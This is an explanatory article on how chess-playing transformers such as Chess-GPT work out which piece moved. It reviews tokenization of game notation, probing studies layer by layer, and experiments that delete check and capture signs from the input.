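# Finding where chess transformers work out which piece moved

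## What the model reads and what it has to work out

A chess transformer is a neural network of the same design as today's language models, trained on chess instead of general text. Some chess transformers learn only from written game records, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and their only training task is to predict how the text continues. They never receive the board position. The move "Nf3" gives the kind of piece that moved (N, a knight) and the square it reached (f3), but not the square it came from.

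Early in a game, a human player fills in the missing starting square without noticing, since only the knight on g1 can get to f3. Thirty moves later, the answer depends on where each knight has been since. A network that keeps producing legal moves has to make up for the missing square somehow, because a later move that assumes the piece is still there may be illegal. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the computations of trained networks, studies where in the network this happens. Nobody has yet published a complete answer.

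A piece's origin square is the square it leaves, and its destination square is the square it reaches. The moving piece is the particular piece a move refers to, identified by its kind and origin square, such as the knight from g1. A move-record model is a transformer trained only to continue game records.

A board-input model, by contrast, receives the position itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines one example, the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network has 15 layers, 109 million parameters, and one input slot for each of the 64 squares. It scores every possible move as a pair of source and target squares, so it never has to work out where a piece came from. Findings about Leela can suggest how a transformer handles chess geometry, but they cannot show how a move-record model recovers an origin square from text.

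### Chess-GPT and its parts

Chess-GPT is a small move-record model that is convenient to study because its code, weights and data are public. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained an 8-layer version with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer version with 50 million. Both trained on 16 million games, about 6.5 billion characters, from the public database of Lichess, a free chess site. Training took 600,000 steps of 100 sequences each, or a little over nine passes through the data. Both networks started from random weights and had no built-in rules of chess.

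Karvonen's 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and scored 46% against the lowest level of the engine Stockfish 16, which Karvonen puts at roughly 1300 Elo, the strength of a casual club player. The 16-layer network reached 99.8% and 64%. Karvonen also compared a random sample of 100 of the network's games with the training set. By the tenth turn, none of them matched a training game, so recitation cannot explain the legal moves. Karvonen then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the content of each square from the network's internal activations. They got up to 99.6% of squares right, so the activations contain a usable representation of the board.

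A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. In Chess-GPT each token is a single character, and the vocabulary contains exactly the 32 characters the format needs: ten digits, the letters a to h, five piece letters, the capital O for castling, the x for captures, and a handful of signs including the full stop, the space and a semicolon that separates games. "Nf3" takes up three positions, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) points out that at the "f" the state of the board is not clearly defined.

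The longest input is 1,023 characters, enough for about 92 turns. Karvonen explains in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that every training batch began with the semicolon and "1." that mark the start of a new game, so the model could rely on starting from the initial position. He also trained a model on blocks of text that mostly began in the middle of a game. That model learned to play too, although its input usually ran on into the beginning of another game.

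At every token position the network keeps a vector of 512 numbers. This vector, the residual stream, starts out holding only which character stands there and how far into the text it is. Each layer then adds to it twice. Leaving out some rescaling of the inputs, one layer of Chess-GPT does this at position *t*:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \mathrm{head}_h(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{MLP}(x_t)$$

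The eight terms in the sum are attention heads. Each head compares the vector at position *t* with the vectors at all positions up to and including *t*, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Only the heads move information between positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time and can combine the information there in ways that addition cannot. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the 32 possible next characters.

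The formula stops at $x_t$ because causal masking prevents each position from using later text. At the "N" in "Nf3", the network has no information about the "f3" that follows, and it can't revise its computation at that position once the "3" has arrived. An attention head is also limited to what lower layers computed at earlier positions, so a head in layer 2 can use only what layer 1 produced there. If a correct board first appears in layer 6 after one move, the early layers can't use it while processing the next.

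### How a record gives a move

Portable Game Notation (PGN) is the usual text format for chess games, and it records moves in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN). The board's columns, called files, run from a to h, and its rows, called ranks, run from 1 to 8, starting from White's side. A move consists of a capital letter for the kind of piece (K, Q, R, B or N) followed by the destination square. Pawns have no letter, so "e4" means that a pawn moved to e4. An "x" before the destination marks a capture, and pawn captures begin with the pawn's starting file, as in "exd5".

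Chess programs exchange moves in a different notation. The protocol text *UCI (=universal chess interface)* specifies a move by its origin square followed by its destination square. For example, "e2e4" is a pawn's double step, and "e7e8q" is a pawn reaching the last rank and becoming a queen. The knight move "Nf3" becomes "g1f3". Unlike SAN, UCI gives the origin square but not the kind of piece. A model that reads "g1f3" has to track which piece stood on g1, but it doesn't have to work out which of two knights moved.

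In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer move-record model on UCI because they wanted to use the notation itself to ask the network about individual pieces. They couldn't do this with SAN. After "e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 d4 h6 B", for example, the B may refer to the bishop on c1 or the one on f1.

A UCI model can be trained to give origin squares by inserting piece letters before a random share of the moves in its training games. In a test of this method, the network received the first 51 to 100 moves of an unseen game, followed by a single letter such as "N". Its answer was valid if its most likely next token was the square of a knight that could legally move. With 200,000 training games, the answer was valid every time when the letter matched the piece that moved next in the game, and 99.6% of the time when it matched any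 other kind of piece that could move. With 15,000 training games, the rate for the piece that moved next was 91.3%.

So a transformer can track pieces well enough to give their squares when prompted. But this test is easier than Chess-GPT's problem, because the move history included every origin square. Any movable knight was also a correct answer, whereas Chess-GPT has to work out which knight went to f3 when it reads "Nf3".

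SAN does include part of the origin when a move would otherwise be ambiguous. *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*, in the rules of the international chess federation (FIDE), gives the example of knights on g1 and e1 that can both go to f3, where the player writes "Ngf3" or "Nef3". If both pieces stand on the same file, the player gives the rank number instead, as in "N5f3" and "N1f3". PGN has much the same rule, but also requires the whole origin square in the rare position where neither the file nor the rank is enough. FIDE also accepts a longer form for every move, such as "Ng1f3", which would remove the problem, but PGN files do not use it.

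PGN adds these extra letters only when two pieces of the same kind could both *legally* move to the square. If one of them could reach the square by its pattern of movement, but moving it would expose its king to check, PGN omits the letters and the reader has to rule that piece out from the position.

### From the written move to the new board

A person with a board, or a simple program, would deal with a SAN move in this order:

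1. Read the kind of piece from the capital letter, or take it to be a pawn if there is no letter. The colour follows from whose turn it is.
2. Read the destination square.
3. List all the pieces of that kind and colour now on the board.
4. Discard those that cannot reach the destination, because of how the piece moves or because something blocks the way.
5. Discard those whose move would leave their own king open to capture.
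6. Empty the origin square, put the piece on the destination, and remove any enemy piece that stood there.

The conditions in steps 4 and 5 come from the rules of FIDE (2022), under which bishops, rooks and queens may not pass over other pieces, and no piece may make a move that exposes its own king to check. An extra file letter or rank number in the notation immediately shortens the list in step 3.

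The amount of work depends heavily on the kind of piece. Each side has only one king, so for king moves the list has one entry. A player's two original bishops always stay on squares of opposite colours, so the colour of the destination square shows which one moved. When a pawn advances, it is the nearest pawn of its side behind the destination on the same file, and when it captures, the text gives its starting file. Knights and rooks need the full procedure most often, along with queens once a promotion has given a player a second one. A test that averages over all moves will therefore include many that required hardly any choice.

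Step 6 also assumes that one piece leaves one square and arrives on another. Three kinds of move don't fit this pattern. In castling, the king and a rook both move. In en passant, a pawn captures an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares. The capturing pawn lands on the square the enemy pawn passed over, not the one where the enemy pawn stands. In promotion, a pawn becomes a different piece as it arrives.

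| Move | SAN in PGN | UCI | Squares whose content changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight from g1 to f3 | Nf3 | g1f3 | g1, f3 |
| Knight on f3 captures on e5 | Nxe5 | f3e5 | f3, e5 |
| White castles on the king's side | O-O | e1g1 | e1, f1, g1, h1 |
| Pawn on e5 captures en passant on d6 | exd6 | e5d6 | e5, d5, d6 |
| Pawn on e7 promotes to a queen | e8=Q | e7e8q | e7, e8 |

The text for kingside castling, "O-O", contains no squares, although the move changes four. An en passant capture written "exd6" looks like any other pawn capture, and the only clue that the captured pawn stood on d5 is that d6 was empty. Even an ordinary capture such as "Nxe5" omits which kind of piece was captured.

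The state of a game also includes more than the arrangement of the pieces. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) is a benchmark that scores networks on recovering the exact state from a list of moves: the content of all 64 squares, the side to move, four castling rights, any square open to an en passant capture and two move counters. A network that only had to follow a finished record could ignore most of these extras, because every recorded "O-O" would be legal. Chess-GPT also has to predict what comes next, and whether castling is possible depends on whether the king has moved before.

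### Two knight moves

In the opening 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Nc3, White's third move puts a knight on c3. Before that move, White's knights are on b1 and f3. A knight moves two squares in a straight line and one to the side. The b1 knight can reach c3 by going two ranks up and one file across, but the f3 knight can't, because c3 is three files away on the same rank. The move therefore starts from b1, which becomes empty, and nothing is captured.

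Geometry alone settles this case, and the kings and other pieces don't matter. But the list of candidates depends on an earlier answer. It includes f3 and not g1 only because the reader worked out that the knight that moved on move 2 came from g1. In a long game, every such list depends on many earlier answers, and one wrong answer leaves the reader with a piece on a square that is actually empty until something corrects the error.

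The second example is harder: 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.e3 O-O 5.Ne2. Before White's fifth move, the knights are on c3 and g1, both a knight's move from e2. But the c3 knight is pinned because it is the only piece between Black's bishop on b4 and the white king on e1. Moving it would expose the king to check, which the rules forbid. Only the g1 knight can go to e2, so the correct PGN is "Ne2", without the extra letter that geometry alone would suggest.

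To see this, a reader must combine facts from across the record. The text gives the bishop's square at Black's third move and the knight's at White's third. The square d2 is empty because its pawn advanced at move 1. The text never gives the king's square, so the reader must infer it from the initial position and the absence of any later king move. Had Black put the bishop on e7 instead of b4, with 3...d5 4.e3 Be7, the same knight move would have to be written "Nge2". If White is about to bring out the g1 knight, Chess-GPT must therefore put a high probability on "e" after "5.N" in the first game and on "g" in the second. Registering pins thus helps the network predict the text.

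Chess-GPT may not check geometry and pins to work out which knight moved. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a linear probe identifies pinned pieces well above its baselines, but the model it probes has 270 million parameters and takes the board as input. A correct result in either of these two games would prove little about Chess-GPT, because knights that go to c3 in the opening usually come from b1, and knights that go to e2 usually come from g1. A network could learn those habits from move frequencies and get both games right without checking geometry or pins. The informative positions are those where the knight does not come from its usual square.

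### The question and what would answer it

The six steps describe the task, but a transformer need not carry them out in that order, or as separate steps at all. It might use step-by-step updating, which computes each board from the board after the previous move, or reading back, which computes the board at one point directly from the earlier moves that affect each square. For example, to decide whether a knight is still on g1, it could check whether any move so far has moved or captured it. *Chess-World-Model* describes the architectural difference behind these options: a recurrent network has to compress the history into one hidden state and update it with every move, while a causal transformer can revisit earlier moves at every step. If the transformer reads back, there may be no single point at which it identifies the g1 knight as the piece that moved. It could compute that g1 is empty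 and that a knight is on e2 separately, with results that happen to agree.

The question is therefore at which token position, in which layer, and through which attention heads and MLPs the network determines the origin square and updates its representation of the board. Karvonen listed a version of this question as future work, asking how the model computes the state of the board "or the location of a specific piece". In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei says the mechanisms behind such representations are unknown and proposes an algorithm by which a transformer trained on PGN games computes them.

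A complete answer would be a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that account for the behaviour. For the game with the pinned knight, it would identify the heads that bring together the kind of piece and its destination, and the position where they do so. It would show where the model gets the squares of the two knights, which component rules out the knight on c3, and whether the bishop on b4 contributes to that. It would then trace how the result leads the residual stream to represent g1 as empty and e2 as occupied, in a form that later layers use to choose legal moves.

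Each link would need support from interventions. If a researcher alters the components that supposedly single out the g1 knight so that they favour the c3 knight, the network should then treat c3 as empty, g1 as occupied, and the rest of the board as before. The same account would also have to cover "Nbd2", where the letter "b" helps identify the knight, as well as rook moves along a blocked rank and castling, or researchers would have to identify which other components handle those cases.

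## How single-character tokens spread a move over several positions

Chess-GPT processes a move such as "Nd2" one character at a time. The position on the board determines how many characters are needed to identify the square the piece came from. The network may identify that square only after processing more characters than necessary.

### One move, character by character

In a game that begins 1.e4 c6 2.d4 d5 3.e5 Bf5 4.Nd2, White's knights stand on b1 and g1 before the fourth move, and only the one on b1 can reach d2. The network reads seven characters from the space after "Bf5" through the space after "Nd2".

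| Character | What the text has settled | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| space | Black's bishop is on f5 and gives no check | White's entire move |
| 4 | Nothing new | White's entire move |
| . | Nothing new | White's entire move |
| N | A white knight moves | Which knight, and where it goes |
| d | In this position, the whole move | Nothing, under the rules |
| 2 | The knight has left b1 for d2 | Nothing about the squares |
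| space | The move gives no check | Black's reply |

The file letter identifies the move here because White's six legal knight moves go to a3, c3, d2, e2, f3 and h3, all on different files, so "Nd" can only continue as "Nd2".

In other positions, the reader needs all three characters to tell which piece moved. After 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 Nf6 3.Nc3 Bf5, the text "4.Ne" fits both knights, because "Ne5" moves the one on f3 and "Ne4" moves the one on c3. If White instead plays 4.Nd2 in this second game, the knight leaves f3 rather than b1, even though the seven characters are the same as before. A file letter after a piece letter can also be ambiguous. The b in "Nb" may be the destination file, as in "Nb5", or the origin file, as in "Nbd2", and the reader has to wait for the next character to know which.

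Doing part of this work early would help Chess-GPT predict the character after the "N". If the network has already matched knights with destination squares by then, it could look up which knight goes with d2 when it reaches the "2". Nobody has published a test of this.

The network could also finish updating the board after the move is complete and still predict only legal moves. In the first game, none of Black's legal replies depends on whether b1 is empty. This first matters at "5.", where White's rook on a1 can go to b1 and no knight can go to c3 any more. The network could therefore leave b1 occupied through Black's reply and empty it at the space, the "5" or the period. Each of those positions passes through all the layers and can use earlier results from the "N", the "d" and the "2".

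### Joining the characters

Before the network can identify the origin square, it probably has to join "N", "d" and "2" into something like "knight to d2". Ordinary language models have a similar task, called detokenization, when a tokenizer splits a word into pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes the hypothesis that early layers do this, and gives the example of neurons that respond to "Libertarian" although the model received it as "Libert" and "arian".

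In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the process in Llama 2-7B, a 32-layer language model. They split words that the model normally reads as one token and measured how closely the vector at the last piece came to resemble the vector for the intact word. They then used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another.

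One test pair was "po" + "or", which the model joins well, and "err" + "or", which it joins badly. The last piece is the same in both, so any difference must come from the first piece. Across such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output at the last piece from the well-joined word's run into the other word's run closed 53% of the gap on average. When the pairs shared their first piece instead, as in "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%. So attention carries a signal about the earlier piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. In longer words, the middle positions pass the signal along.

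If the work is split the same way at the "2" of "Nd2", heads would fetch the "N" and the "d", and an MLP would combine them with the "2". It is hard to guess how many layers this takes in Chess-GPT. Busigin and Pinter found that joining took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to relative distances, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Chess-GPT is of the second type, and its smaller version has only 8 layers. But in all twelve models, joining took the first 6 to 30% of the layers, which would be at most two or three layers out of 8. Chess-GPT also has far fewer combinations to learn than a model of English.

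The comparison has a more basic limit, because the pieces of a word are enough to identify it, but "Nd2" doesn't include the knight's starting square, b1, which the network has to infer from the earlier moves.

### Where researchers took their readings

Karvonen probed the board at each period, where White is to move, and at the space before each Black move. He trained separate probes for the two positions because the network represents a piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, so the same knight changes category with every move. A linear probe trained to tell white pieces from black ones directly got only 86% of squares right.

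*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* kept only the periods, partly because the board is unclear at the "f" in "Nf3" and partly because linear probes find little information about the board at some characters. The paper doesn't name those characters, but a list of them would begin to show when the update happens.

Reading only at periods is sensible for checking whether the network has a correct board, but it hides most of the timing. Suppose Black answers 4.Nd2 with 4...e6. The period in "5." comes six characters after the "2". If a probe correctly shows b1 empty at that period, the network may have emptied the square at the "2", at the space after it, during Black's reply, or at the period. For Black's own move the gap is three characters, or four once the move numbers have two digits. The space before Black's reply is a better place to look for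 White's move, since it comes only one character after the "2".

Accuracy averaged over the whole board is also a poor measure of whether a probe has tracked the moving piece. An ordinary move changes 2 of the 64 squares, so a probe could miss the latest move every time and still score about 97%. Karvonen's best probe scores 99.6%, which is about one wrong square in every four boards, so its boards must nearly always include the latest move.

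Probing every character would take little effort. Karvonen's public code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, already assigns a board to each character of a game and then selects the positions to probe. Training probes for the 8-layer network takes about ten minutes on a modest graphics card. The experimenter would still need to decide what counts as correct in the middle of a move. One solution would be to score only the origin and destination squares and compare the probe's output with both the old board and the new one.

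Such an experiment would also need new probes trained for each kind of character. Kutasov and Steinberg studied a sparse autoencoder for Chess-GPT, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features chosen from several thousand. They sorted the characters of 100 games into seven groups, such as periods, piece letters and file letters, and checked where each feature was strongly active. Almost half of the features were strongly active mainly in one group. A probe trained at periods may rely on directions that the network hardly uses at a digit, so its failure at a digit wouldn't show that the activations there lack the board state.

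### When the notation gives the origin

UCI notation avoids much of this problem. Toshniwal and colleagues gave every square its own token, so their network receives "g1f3" as the origin, "g1", followed by the destination, "f3", and does not have to assemble either square from a letter and a digit. At first they also put a marker between moves, but they dropped it because performance did not suffer without it.

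The notation still omits the kind of piece. To test whether their network recovers it, Toshniwal and colleagues gave the network a game followed by an origin square and checked whether its most likely destination was legal. After training on 200,000 games, the network gave a legal destination 97.7% of the time when the square held the piece that moved next in the game, and 91.9% of the time when it held another piece that could move. A legal destination has to fit both the piece on the origin square and whatever blocks its way, so the network usually recovers the kind of piece.

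A UCI network also has to keep the board up to date, which can fail even when the text gives a move's origin and destination. In *ChessGPT*, Gillin (2026) trained a 12-layer network on about 40,000 games in UCI. Despite the name, this is not Karvonen's model. In one position White's king had moved from e1 to f1, but the probe showed e1 occupied and f1 empty. This is a single example from a personal project with little training data, and the mistake could be the probe's. Still, a probe can show the origin square as occupied even when the text names that square.

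Several other studies use UCI. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trains a decoder, usually a linear probe, to read the board from a network's hidden state after a sequence of moves. *Chess-World-Model* gives each move as a source and a target square. Reading the board accurately from such networks is therefore only weak evidence about Chess-GPT.

### What the plus sign contributes

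PGN adds a "+" to a move that gives check and a "#" to one that gives checkmate. A reader who knows the position can recognise both without these symbols. Kutasov and Steinberg tested whether Chess-GPT needs the "+" in a five-day project for the training programme ARENA. They warn that their code may contain bugs.

When games were cut off just before a "+", Chess-GPT predicted the "+" about 97% of the time. This figure covers only moves that did give check, so it doesn't show how often the network expects a "+" where none belongs. When the "+" was deleted from the text, so that "Nd4+ 26." became "Nd4 26.", the share of legal moves among Chess-GPT's predictions for White's next move fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. Almost none of the thirty sparse autoencoder features that had looked like excellent detectors of check became active without the "+".

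When Kutasov and Steinberg artificially raised all thirty of those features in positions without a check, "K" became by far the most likely next character, as if the king had to move. The features therefore influence the output, but they seem to depend on the written "+". This affects how to interpret a result in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, where a linear probe for check, read at the period before White's move, reached a perfect F1 score, meaning it had no missed cases or false alarms. Whenever White is in check, a "+" appears three or four characters before that period, so the probe may be detecting the sign.

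A second short project, by a team at the research bootcamp ARBOx3, repeated the deletion. Yusuf reports in *Checking out models* that in check positions the network chose a legal move 99.3% of the time with the "+" and 57.6% without it. To recover the lost accuracy, the team trained the network further on 10,000 games with every "+" removed. It then chose a legal move 92.2% of the time without the sign and 97.9% with it.

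Yusuf concludes that the original network cannot detect a check without the "+", and that the extra training forced it to develop a new way of computing checks from the pieces. The first project makes this hard to accept, because a network that predicts 97% of the plus signs before they appear must already have information about the check at the last character of the move. More likely, it uses that information to predict the "+", and later positions then rely on the "+" in the text. The extra training used only one game for every 1,600 in the original training set, so it may have taught the network to rely more on a computation it already had, although neither project tested this.

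Deleting the check sign also adds false information, because in correct PGN a space directly after a move means that the move does not give check. The edited text, "Nd4 26.", is also in a form that was absent from the network's training data. The fall to 57.6% therefore combines the effect of losing a useful sign with the effect of misleading text, and the two projects can't separate them. Both projects tested the same public network with the same edit, so their similar results confirm the measurement more than the explanation.

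The network's check predictions give some evidence about timing, because it makes them at the last character of the move. In the ARBOx3 project, Yusuf also tested 1,000 checkmates. With "+" and "#" removed from the input, the network correctly predicted "#" in 72.9% of them. Of all the wrong predictions in the checkmate tests, 99.5% were a "+". This suggests that the network had almost always detected an attack on the king by the last character of the move, even when it missed the checkmate.

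Most checks, however, depend only on where the moving piece arrives, and that square is in the text. Discovered checks would be more informative. In these, a piece moves out of the way and opens a line from a rook, bishop or queen behind it to the enemy king, so the network must use the square the piece left to predict the "+" from the board. If Chess-GPT predicted these plus signs as reliably as others, after accounting for the usual frequency of checks, that would be good evidence that it had determined the origin square by the last digit. Neither project reports discovered checks separately.

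### Captures and extra letters

Removing the "x" from a capture affects Chess-GPT less than removing the "+". In the ARBOx3 project, the network chose legal moves 99.1% of the time with the "x" and 89.6% without it. As with the "+", deleting the "x" makes the text misleading, because "Ne5" implies that e5 was empty and "Nxe5" implies that it was occupied.

Further training did not repair this damage. After training on 1,000 games without "x", the share of legal moves fell to about 44% whether or not the input contained the sign, and 10,000 games gave a similar result. Yusuf suggests that the "x" may be more basic to how the network processes moves, but also that the training set-up may have been unsuitable. The second explanation is plausible because the network got much worse even on normal text, so the result provides little evidence about how Chess-GPT handles captures.

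These signs can give the network information that an experimenter assumes it computed from the board. The "x" in "Nxe5" shows that an enemy piece was captured on e5, so the network doesn't need to have tracked that piece. "Nxe5" and "Ne5" also differ in notation as well as in what happens on the board, and the extra character shifts every later one by one position.

Disambiguating letters cause the most direct problem. The "b" in "Nbd2" gives the origin file, so a probe for the origin square could do well on such moves by detecting that letter. Leaving out the letter is also informative, because plain "Nd2" implies that only one knight could legally make the move. Deleting the "b" when a second knight can also reach d2 produces text that never appears in correct PGN, as does deleting the "+" from a move that gives check.

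Chess-GPT seems to have only partial information beforehand about whether it will need a letter showing which piece moved. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a linear probe for whether two pieces of the same kind could go to the same square had an F1 score of 0.72 at the period before White's move, compared with 0.13 in an untrained network. Chess-GPT may work this out only after the "N", when it has just one kind of piece to consider, or it may represent it in a way that a linear probe misses.

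A test of how Chess-GPT finds the origin should therefore report moves with an "x", a "+" or an extra letter separately. Plain moves such as 4.Nd2 make a better test, because the two versions above are written identically and only the earlier moves show whether the knight came from b1 or f3.

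## Where the board becomes readable, layer by layer

Researchers can also compare probes trained after each layer at a single character of a move. This shows roughly how deep in the network the board can be read accurately, but it gives much weaker evidence about where the network works out which piece moved.

### How a board probe works

A board probe treats each square as a multiple-choice question with 13 answers: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece belonging to either player. Karvonen trained a separate probe for every square and every layer. For square *i* and layer *l*, the probe computes

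$$P_{i,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(A_l W_{i,l})$$

Here $A_l$ is the vector of 512 numbers in the residual stream after layer *l*, and $W_{i,l}$ is a weight matrix with 512 rows and 13 columns, one for each answer. Multiplying them gives 13 scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the network's. Reading a whole board takes 64 probes per layer, with about 426,000 weights in total.

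Each column of weights is also a board direction. The column for "my knight" in the matrix for f3, for example, is the direction for "my knight on f3". Because a linear probe can only weight and add the 512 numbers, it has little capacity to work out a position from a list of moves. If a probe reads the board accurately, the network must have done most of that computation. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games outside the network's training data and tested them on another 10,000.

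The choice of labels matters too, as earlier work on the board game Othello showed. Othello players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over the opposing discs they enclose. OthelloGPT is an 8-layer transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes on OthelloGPT classified at most 75% of squares correctly when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", but reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty".

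OthelloGPT represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. The same black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a single linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading after every move. A small non-linear probe can do this by combining "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, and such probes reached 98.7% accuracy even with the labels "black" and "white".

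Chess-GPT shows the same pattern, which is why Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes per layer for White's turns and another for Black's. But training a separate probe for every square ignores any structure the squares share. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) makes this point about OthelloGPT, where the square and the colour of a disc are distinct concepts.

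### Accuracy at each depth

Karvonen's best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one, compared with 74.7% and 75.0% in untrained networks with random weights. A probe can reach about 75% even if the network doesn't track the board, because many squares are usually empty and many pieces are still where they started, especially early in a game. Even an untrained network's activations contain information about how far along the text is, which roughly indicates how far the game has gone.

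*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* shows how much these easy squares contribute. After the first layer of Chess-GPT, a sparse autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.52 for reconstructing the board when pieces on their starting squares counted, and 0.01 when they didn't. After layer 6, leaving out those pieces and empty squares lowered a linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98. The scores at the two depths are not strictly comparable, because sparse autoencoders recover less of the board than linear probes even at layer 6. But the paper reports that linear probes also find very little of the board after layer 1, so nearly everything they can read about moved pieces becomes readable between layers 1 and 6.

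In Karvonen's 8-layer network, the board could be read most accurately at layer 6. The 16-layer network reached comparable accuracy only at layer 12. Both networks took about three quarters of their depth, so the six layers in the smaller network were not a fixed requirement of the task.

One plausible reason is that training doesn't reward a network for finishing the board early, as long as the board is ready for the layers that choose the next character. A deeper network can spread the work over more layers, and its final board was slightly more accurate. But Karvonen compared only one network of each size, so the match at three quarters may be a coincidence.

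The 16-layer network probably doesn't need all twelve layers to work out the board. *Chess-World-Model* trained transformers directly to output the state after each move, and a four-layer version got at least 99.85% of complete states right on human games. Its task was easier than Chess-GPT's, because each move arrived as a single token that included the origin square.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, probed every layer of a 12-layer network trained on games in UCI notation. The probes got 78% of squares right before the first layer, 82% after layer 1, 90% after layer 3 and 95% after layers 6 to 8. Accuracy then fell slightly, to 93% or 94%. The paper puts the peak between layers 7 and 8.

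| Network | Notation | Layers | Best square accuracy | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, smaller | SAN | 8 | 99.1% | Layer 6 |
| Karvonen, larger | SAN | 16 | 99.6% | Layer 12 |
| Davis and colleagues | UCI | 12 | 95% | Layers 7 to 8 |
| OthelloGPT, in Nanda and colleagues | Othello squares | 8 | 99.6% | Seventh of eight depths |

At 95% accuracy, about three squares per board are wrong, yet this network recommended legal moves 99.9% of the time. Much of the error probably comes from the probes. Davis and colleagues trained them on the last five tokens of each game, when the pieces are furthest from their starting squares, while Karvonen's average includes many easy early positions.

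They also trained separate probes for White's start square, White's end square, Black's start square, Black's end square and promotions. Fixing the player in this way makes the labels "white" and "mine" interchangeable, so the results can't show which encoding the network uses.

The best layer also depends on how the network is read. When Davis and colleagues read the same network through sparse autoencoders, accuracy peaked at 88% in layer 10. Even with a single method, the best layer may be only slightly better than others. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the accuracy of OthelloGPT's board probe was 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% after its last three layers. The differences are so small that the study used the first of the three for all its experiments.

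### Whole boards and recently changed squares

A board with one wrong square is a wrong board, so accuracy per square overstates how often a probe recovers the position. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of getting all 64 right would be

$$0.991^{64} \approx 0.56 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.996^{64} \approx 0.77$$

for Karvonen's 8-layer and 16-layer networks. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A probe that misses a knight's move from g1 to f3 shows a knight on g1 and nothing on f3, which is two errors from one mistake. If every faulty board had exactly two wrong squares, about 71% and 87% of boards would be fully correct.

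The averages allow a much wider range for whole-board accuracy. The 8-layer network's probes make about 0.58 errors per board. As few as 42% of boards could be entirely correct if no board had more than one error, or as many as 99% if nearly all the errors fell on a few boards. Karvonen gives accuracy by square and by kind of piece, but not for whole boards.

*Chess-World-Model* counts a predicted state as correct only if all 75 of its labels are right. A similar count for Chess-GPT, over all 64 squares, would show how many whole boards the probes recover.

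Which squares the probe gets wrong matters more than how many. If all the errors in Karvonen's 8-layer network fell on the two squares that an ordinary move changes, the probe could miss the latest move 29% of the time and still be 99.1% accurate. For the 16-layer network, the limit is about 13%. The real rates are probably lower, since some errors must fall on other squares, but we can't tell how much lower from the published averages.

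In Karvonen's 8-layer network, the probe's F1 scores were lower for the opponent's pieces than for the player's own, for all six kinds of piece. Pawns scored 0.980 for the opponent and 0.997 for the player, and rooks scored 0.973 and 0.986. The 16-layer network showed the same pattern for every kind except pawns. The difference may be because the opponent has just moved when the probe reads the board.

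One would expect this if the latest move were the hardest part of the board to read. But the network may also represent the player's own pieces more clearly because it is about to predict a move by one of them. Measuring accuracy on squares vacated one, two or ten moves earlier would help separate these explanations. If the latest move is the problem, accuracy should be low for newly vacated squares and recover after a few moves.

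The choice of test games could also hide errors. At the largest size *Chess-World-Model* tested, its four architectures got 99.95% to 99.99% of states right on human games, but only 96.60% to 99.03% on random legal games of the same lengths. A probe tested only on Lichess games may therefore look more reliable than it is, because common openings make many origin squares easy to guess.

A network may not need to represent the whole board correctly to play legally. In OthelloGPT, Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were right with the earliest at which the predicted legal moves were right. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. In some positions, no layer gave a fully correct board. Chess-GPT's high rate of legal moves is therefore weak evidence that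 it tracks every square.

### Different routes to the same position

The openings 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 and 1.c4 e6 2.d4 Nf6 lead to the same position. If a network's internal state depended only on the position, it should be nearly the same after both. Davis and colleagues tested this on 200,000 move sequences from their UCI network. They grouped sequences that ended in the same position, kept groups of at least ten, and compared the network's vectors within each group.

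Davis and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Vectors from the same position were more similar to each other than average at every depth, by 0.04 before the first layer, 0.24 after layer 1, 0.54 after layer 7 and 0.70 after layer 12. The difference at the last layer was 7.6 standard deviations of the similarity between random pairs. They conclude that the residual stream is path-independent, meaning that it represents a position the same way whatever the order of moves.

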